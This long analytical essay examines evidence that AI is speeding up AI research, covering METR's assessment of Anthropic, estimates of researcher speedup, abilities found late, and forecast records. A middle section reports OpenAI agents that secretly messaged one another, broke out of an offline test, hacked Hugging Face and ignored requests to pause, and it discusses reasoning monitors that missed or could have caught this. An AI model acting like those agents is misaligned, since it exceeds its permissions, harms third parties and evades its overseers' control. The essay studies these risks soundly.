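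METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

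If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's estimates. (On a multiplicative scale, 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.)

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is roughly what a useful warning of unaided development would look like, since research has sped up but still needs people.

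### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list what was missing, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter even if it were public.

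Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a reasonable fear if AI research is speeding up.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also said it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

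Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and noted that OpenAI had published far more detailed data. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted version.

### Why released models show a weaker trend

People outside Anthropic can plot only the models it has released, and a single jump with Mythos could explain those data points, as Mowshowitz observed. Later models are needed to test whether it does.

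Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. Six months after the last model, a new and larger one scores 15 points higher instead of the expected 7.5. The extra 7.5 points could be a one-time bonus from the larger size, or the pace could have doubled. The next model, another six months later, should score 22.5 points above the starting level if the bonus was one-time, or 30 points above if the pace has doubled.

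These later points come from Anthropic's unreleased models. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and a single jump no longer fitted the data.

Not all the extra models are independent evidence, however. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and noticed that two of the internal models shared dates with public ones. Each pair was probably two versions of the same model. The scores in each pair differed by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay thought the data also fitted a combination of both explanations, with a substantial jump when Mythos arrived and a pace 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a large acceleration,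 but a forecaster who extrapolated from the 1.9 figure would be treating part of a one-time gain as if it recurred every year.

The gap between internal and public models also matters more as progress speeds up. If a lab keeps a model to itself for three months when progress is twice as fast as before, outsiders are behind by as much progress as six months used to bring.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researcher speed

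If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speedup at roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

**From overall progress to algorithms.** A model's capability depends on how much computation the lab puts into training and on how well its algorithms use that computation. Cotra treats capability as the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. Let a be the old growth rate from better algorithms and c the growth rate from more computation. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithms have to supply 2(a + c) − c, which is 2a + c. Algorithmic progress must then be faster by this factor:

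(2a + c) / a = 2 + c/a

The factor is 3 if algorithms and computation used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

**From algorithms to researchers.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

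algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment computing)^0.5

If computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

A lab that progresses twice as fast uses up its easy ideas twice as fast but still hires at about the old rate, so AI must make up the difference. Suppose that each year of progress at the old pace raises the labour needed for further progress 1.5 times, and that hiring used to cover the increase. After a year at double pace, the lab has made two years of progress but hiring has covered only one of them, so the lab needs 1.5 times as much extra labour from AI. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 6 to 13.5. Cotra doesn't use these numbers, but arrives at "maybe" ten and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

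A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, with thinking, reading, typing and everything else sped up equally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

Cotra notes that the result agrees surprisingly well with informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. The staff voted by emoji in Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement may be a coincidence, because people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Participants in METR's first trial were 19 percent slower with AI but believed they had been faster.

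The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's whole range and to the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Researcher speed needed, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x to 1.6x | 2.1x to 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.05x to 2.4x | 4.2x to 5.8x |
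| 2x | 2.5x to 3x | 6.3x to 9x |
| 3x | 4x to 5x | 16x to 25x |

METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3, and the researcher speed required for 3 is roughly ten times that required for 1.3. Concluding that researchers at Anthropic work several times as fast is therefore safer than relying on the figure of ten.

### An estimate from lines of code

In mid-2026 Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's first time-horizon paper, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's eightfold rise in code made a researcher. This was a personal analysis, and others at METR disagree with it. Code output per person had risen quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

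Kwa's simplest model also uses a Cobb-Douglas formula:

U = M^β

In this model, if AI multiplies a researcher's code output by 8, and coding took up half of their working time before AI, their overall output rises by a factor of 2.83 (the square root of 8). The model assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work.

The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking or writing, because researchers also change how they spend their time. In the table, σ (sigma) measures how easily code can replace that other work.

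| σ | Coding speed that would explain 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers stop coding once they have enough, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much code in so little time. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding and needn't be nearly as fast. Either way, their overall output is a little under three times what it was.

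The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up throwaway scripts much more than the code for a large training run. Allowing for that, Kwa estimates a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. AI may also write longer programs that do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task with access to AI, though this comes from only ten people. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also spend time on code that is fun to write but adds little to the research. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times.

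Kwa converts this into the speed of R&D using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes R&D 1.77 times as fast, and researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as fast for R&D to double in speed. Kwa's result is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that its overall speed-up was well below a factor of two.

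Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 can't be compared directly, because Kwa's figure covers the spring and only the gain from coding, while Cotra's covers October and everything researchers do. Even so, the two are hard to reconcile. If code output doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, researchers would be four times as fast by Kwa's formula. To be ten times as fast, they would also have to do all their other work, including reading, discussing results and deciding what to try, more than six times as fast.

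That is hard to believe of people whose work METR describes as mainly AI-assisted. The gap nearly closes if AI is responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up rather than the full doubling. A 1.7-fold speed-up requires researchers to work 4.2 to 5.8 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's formula gives 4.6 times as fast, assuming 16 times as much code and a 1.3-fold gain on other work.

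### Doubts about the doubling

Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, so including their scores would make the comparison less clear. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly for part of the earlier period and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

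Epoch AI's index also began rising nearly twice as fast around the time labs turned to reasoning models in 2024, and that acceleration did not come from AI doing research. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one since October 2025. This doesn't show that the recent acceleration had a similar cause, but to rule that out, readers have to trust METR's attribution of it to AI, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that attribution.

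The figures from OpenAI and Google also give less reason to expect rapid automation. Naam's comparisons imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9. Yet OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. These figures suggest that success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, but that agents fail often enough on short tasks that someone has to check almost all their work. Such agents could speed up researchers a great deal and still be far from developing software unaided.

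Naam's argument doesn't refute METR's finding, though. It uses little or no Anthropic data, and Anthropic may be ahead. Anthropic reports that 26 percent of the work in August was done with only high-level supervision, so people were still closely involved in about three quarters of it. The two findings conflict only if AI must work alone before it can double the pace of research.

### Different answers in public and in private

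Anthropic's estimates moved towards METR's during 2026. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up research by well under a factor of 2. In August, its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz notes that by late September, its system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

The private version of the August report was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the acceleration could plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but an official who read only the public report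 in August could have taken it to mean that a doubling was still some way off, and would not have learned until November 5 how close to two the company's estimate had been.

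## Abilities discovered only after release or in use

Models have repeatedly turned out to be more capable than people thought, because nobody had yet prompted them the right way, given them suitable tools, used them on long enough tasks or run enough of them together. If the same happened with unaided software development, the ability could be in use before anyone knew about it, and labs would be unable to give any advance warning.

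### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave school arithmetic problems to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already offering to customers. When they asked for the answer directly, the model got 17.7 percent right on a set called MultiArith. Without changing the model, they then added the sentence "Let's think step by step", which led it to write out its reasoning before answering. Its score rose to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on a harder set, GSM8K.

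The delay was short here. The experiments began in April 2022 and the paper came out in May, so customers had been using the model for at least a few weeks. Another team had already found that models reason better after seeing a few problems solved step by step. But that team assumed that a model needs such examples, and didn't report how well it did without them.

The usual way of testing would also have missed most of this ability. When Kojima and colleagues showed the model eight example problems with answers but no reasoning, a common way to improve performance, it scored 33.8 percent on MultiArith. When the examples included the reasoning, it scored 93 percent.

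Scores also rose much more with model size when the sentence led models to reason step by step than when they answered directly, so a forecaster who had tested small models only with direct questions would have expected too little of larger ones. The sentence brought no gain on common-sense questions or single-step arithmetic. Reasoning models now work through problems without being told to, so it would probably reveal little today, and nobody has a list of the prompts that would reveal more.

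### Tools and cheap further training

Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools, a better scaffold or a little more training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such techniques and put their benefits on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ / C

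C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model to the same score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from the tools (C′/C) was more than 20.

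Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives some of them.

| Technique | Tested on | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1x |
| Reasoning step by step | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10x |
| Agent with a memory that can learn from its mistakes | Short coding tasks | Over 10 | None | 80x |
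| Choosing among thousands of candidate programs | Coding problems | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a separate checker | Mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training on human examples and preferences | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1x |

The training behind the last figure brought no improvement on many other language tests, so the gains are uneven. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the overall picture was informative. Many of the figures are lower bounds.

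These gains can be converted into time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that "effective" training computation, which counts better training methods as well as more computers, was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain nearly 16 months, so one new technique could bring an ability forward by about a year on the tasks it helps with. The paper estimated growth at more than thirtyfold a year with such techniques included, so a forecast based only on the original training would leave out a good part of the progress.

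Further training of this kind typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, so these percentages would equal $500,000 and $5,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that developers could improve models significantly at low cost after the initial training. With access to the model, many people outside the lab could therefore find an ability that the lab had missed.

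Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a lab introduces protections before its AI reaches the level of ability it considers dangerous. To allow for a single twentyfold gain, the lab would have to act about 16 months of progress early. That is a heavy burden if the gain never comes, and the buffer may still be too small, because developers can combine techniques. Google's PaLM scored 25.5 percent on MultiArith, 66.1 percent with step-by-step reasoning, and 89 percent when it also tried several lines of reasoning and the researchers took the most common answer.

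Many techniques help only once a model is good enough to use them. A scaffold that a lab tries and drops as useless may work with the next model. Similarly, Anthropic had offered its coding agent, Claude Code, since February 2025, but many programmers found it reliable enough for everyday work only after new models came out in November.

### The coding models of November 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 within about two weeks. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews most major models, recorded first impressions and what other programmers wrote later. The dates below are those of his posts.

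| Date | Writer | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| November 13, 2025 | Willison | Lists the new features of GPT-5.1 and finds its test drawings slightly worse than GPT-5's |
| November 19 | Willison | Notes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max leads SWE-bench Verified by 0.7 percentage points |
| Late November | Willison | Reviews Opus 4.5 under a title about how hard it has become to evaluate new models |
| December | Willison | Has an agent convert a large program to another language in 4.5 hours, which works "beyond my expectations" |
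| January 4, 2026 | Willison | Calls the new models "an inflection point" |
| February 18 | Paul Ford, in the New York Times | Recalls that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November |
| February 26 | Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | Writes that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" |
| February 27 | Max Woolf, until then a sceptic | Considers the models since Opus 4.5 ten times better than those of a few months earlier |

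Willison, who follows these models more closely than almost anyone, took about six weeks from the release of Opus 4.5 to call it a turning point. The others in the table published their accounts about three months after the release. In *LLM digest* (simonw, 2025), published under his GitHub username, Willison still summed up November as a month in which the best model for code "changed hands four times". Readers would have learned that the labs were competing closely, but not that programming was about to change.

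By the following May, Willison was telling an audience of programmers that the "real news from November was that the coding agents got good", and that this had taken a little while to become clear (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*, 2026). Some of the delay arose because many programmers first had time to try the agents properly over the Christmas holidays, according to another copy of the talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. A ten-minute trial also shows little difference between an agent that can work for an hour without going wrong and its predecessor.

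In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) described the models as incremental improvements that happened to cross "an invisible line" between agents that often make mistakes and agents that people can rely on every day. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, an agent that improves from 98 to 99 percent on each step goes from finishing 36 percent of tasks to 61 percent. A programmer who has to rescue two tasks out of three may well do the work by hand, but handing it over starts to make sense when only two in five need rescuing.

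The public measurements gave some evidence of a change but were inconclusive. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by only a few points. METR's first time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly twice its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but very uncertain. On the day it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic called it the best model in the world for coding. But Google and OpenAI had also released strong coding models in the same week or so, and readers could not tell which announcement mattered.

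Programmers who noticed the change also had trouble convincing others. Woolf complained that nobody could say in public how much better the new models were without sounding like someone selling AI, even though it was true. By then it was too late for advance warning, but people were slow to believe in an ability that anyone with a subscription could have checked in an afternoon.

These accounts are limited as evidence because they are personal impressions, mostly from people who enjoy the technology, and METR's first trial found that programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The details also vary. Willison's January post credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, while his September post named Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Karpathy dated the change to December. But the records of programmers' output studied by Demirer and colleagues and by He and colleagues also show a sharp change after Opus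 4.5, so the enthusiasm reflected a real improvement.

Engineers at Anthropic also seem to have taken time to discover what their models could do. Code output per engineer there more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The release of Opus 4.6 in February accounts for some of that rise. The rest may have come from engineers learning what they could hand over to models they already had.

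### Agents working in large numbers

In January 2026 Willison described experiments by Wilson Lin, at the company behind the Cursor code editor, on how much a large fleet of coding agents could do. Around the same time Willison reported on FastRender, a web browser that thousands of agents had built in parallel. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed whether such a project was possible. The quality of the result is harder to judge, because thousands of agents can write far more code than anyone will read.

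OpenAI made a similar discovery by accident, with much worse consequences. In July 2026, it gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of difficult cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, the agents instead found a way to leave messages for one another and got online. Looking for the answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained private information.

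OpenAI had not expected its models to be able to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relatives below the company's highest level of cyber ability. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Two days after the card was published, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. In its first public statement on the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

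The Hugging Face break-in does not quite refute the system card. A more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of it, although agents running Sol also took part. The card covered what a model could do by itself, and these agents had help. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target. Still, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level.

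OpenAI's late-August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes much of the result to the number of agents involved. By sharing what they found, the agents could combine the work and computing power of separate tests and achieve far more than any could have alone. Some searched for weaknesses while others coordinated. Agents took over where others had stopped, and some traded help on one problem for help on another.

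The collaboration was inefficient. Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. The agents also gained nothing from collaborating. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI knew that its models could cooperate, because it trains and sells systems in which several agents share a task. It had not expected agents with separate tasks to start cooperating without being asked, and it now thinks they carried the habit over from that training. So OpenAI discovered a tendency as much as an ability. A test that assumes agents will work separately will underestimate what they can do if they cooperate.

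A large software project also requires dividing work, leaving notes and continuing what somebody else began, so a lab that tests its coding agents one at a time could underestimate what several hundred of them could build together. But the gain may be smaller for software than for hacking. Once one agent finds a way into a system, all the others can use it, whereas hundreds of pieces of a program are useful only if they fit together.

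### Eight weeks of early signs

People at OpenAI had seen some warning signs. An agent first left a message for other agents on May 12, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden use of the internet. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a security tool raised an alarm about the same activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Early in July, the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's own systems and the security team stepped in. The leaders of the response did not know about the messages, or did not realise what they meant.

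On July 20, about eight weeks after its staff first saw its agents exchanging messages, OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and announced it. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

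OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised contact between agents had gradually become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Somebody could have followed this trend, but OpenAI measured it only afterwards, with monitors it had improved using what it knew from the incident. Staff saw the behavior in time, but the people who could have stopped the tests either didn't hear about it or didn't think it was serious.

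### Abilities found before release

OpenAI did better with its next major model, Astra. On August 7, before releasing it, the company disclosed that Astra might pose a significant cybersecurity risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls a model Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating.

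The system card of September 3 confirmed it, and Forkast reports that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. The public therefore had almost four weeks' notice. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first and extend access for defensive work later. This is roughly how a warning should work, although four weeks is very little time to repair a hospital's computers.

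OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra 17 days after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in may have contributed to the disclosure, because it gave OpenAI strong reasons to test thoroughly and be open about the results. Outside testers have also found research abilities early, as METR did with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026.

Unexpected abilities may be harder to detect in Astra. Forkast reports that Astra leaves a much less readable record of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI's monitors depend on such records, and so did much of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

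### How common late discoveries are

Nobody knows what share of important abilities people discover late. A list of known cases will contain too many surprises, because people rarely write about a model that does what its developer's tests indicated, and researchers who try 50 new prompts are likely to publish the one that quadruples a score. The survey by Davidson and colleagues has the same bias, because it draws on papers that introduced successful techniques.

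Other surprises never become public. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which noticed and announced it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned of their behavior much later or not at all. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. No list of surprises can include the abilities of current models that nobody has found yet.

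A fairer count would start from what labs write before they know the outcome. System cards contain many statements about what a model can't do, such as OpenAI's July 9 statement about complete attacks. Somebody could collect these statements for every major model and check six months later how many were wrong. This would still miss abilities no lab thought to mention, but it would include the cases where a lab's statement remained true.

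The known delays are short, from about six weeks for the November models to eight weeks for the agents' messages, but they are long compared with the time available. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, a month-long time horizon is about nine and a half months away. If people took eight weeks to recognise that the ability had arrived, the delay would add about a fifth to that time.

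## Forecasts and surveys checked against what happened

Discovering an ability late does less harm if people have already predicted it and prepared for it. One way to check whether they predicted it is to compare the numbers and dates in old forecasts with the results. Errors in both directions suggest that progress was hard to predict. If forecasters repeatedly expect too little, they probably misread signs they had. But ten forecasts that were all too low may reflect a single mistake, because when progress speeds up, everyone who assumed the old pace will predict too little.

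### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the predictions of 421 people, whom the publication AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they took rapid progress more seriously than most people do.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more varied panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a newer round of the panel's forecasts.

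| Forecaster | Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest group (median) | RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest group | SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest group | Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| AI Digest group | OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| AI Digest group | FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
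| Todd | FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Panel's experts (median) | Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The AI Digest group's forecasts were too high on some tests and too low on others, but almost exactly right on RE-Bench, the test closest to AI R&D. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models. The group was furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters had expected labs to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

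The FrontierMath forecasts are the best evidence that people misread the signs, because the later forecasters had more evidence and did much worse. The AI Digest group correctly predicted a score of about 40 percent for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd predicted only 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel expected.

Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged low scores. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it looks smaller.

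The panel's forecast for time horizons went out of date even faster. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed, so most of the growth the experts expected in eight months happened within three weeks. The median expert also thought AI would not reach eight hours until 2030. METR's November results suggest that the 80 percent horizon is now about five and a half hours. If so, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027 at the current pace.

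Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. This counts against dismissing their statements as sales talk, although anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of it.

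### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of automated AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought a long delay was also possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and the others' ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s.

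*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was roughly 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score had reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall grade came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17 percent of the prediction. This objection is serious because the scenario depends on that speedup.

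By then the authors had already postponed their forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The table shows Kokotajlo's medians. An "Automated Coder" is an AI that a leading lab would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI good enough that the lab would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

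| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision, which followed a run of longer time horizons. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

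In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time in months, and u(t) is the uplift after t months. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' coding speed, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, reaching that level in May 2028. If today's uplift is instead the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the growth takes 13 months and ends in September 2027. People who disagree about when AI will automate coding may therefore disagree mostly about how much it helps today.

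In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which overturned these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Their medians for a Superhuman AI Researcher now fall between May and November 2027, at least a year earlier than Kokotajlo's August figure.

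The new dates come from several methods. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Most of the other simple extrapolations give late 2027, and one based on staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. The runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. This result deserves less weight because those runs were very unlikely under the model, and the group has not worked out why the model was wrong. The revision also depends heavily on one estimate, and METR could not publish most of the evidence behind it.

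Other forecasters changed their minds in the same order. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks predictions from several people and finds that only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. Their errors didn't all run in one direction. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) said there had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour time horizons by then, but progress had been only somewhat faster than before, without any large jumps. Forecasters who had watched for a jump and seen none pushed their dates back, and three months later the coding models that changed many programmers' minds arrived.

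### Reactions to the assessment of Anthropic

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This fits Greenblatt's estimate, which AI Futures cited in August, that AI had multiplied research labour by 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula for the speed of R&D, that makes research about 1.34 times as fast. If METR is right, the mistake was probably to underestimate how much AI already helped researchers.

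Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another error of this kind. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimates that they are around 20 times as long. At METR's November pace, this fivefold error amounts to more than eight months of progress.

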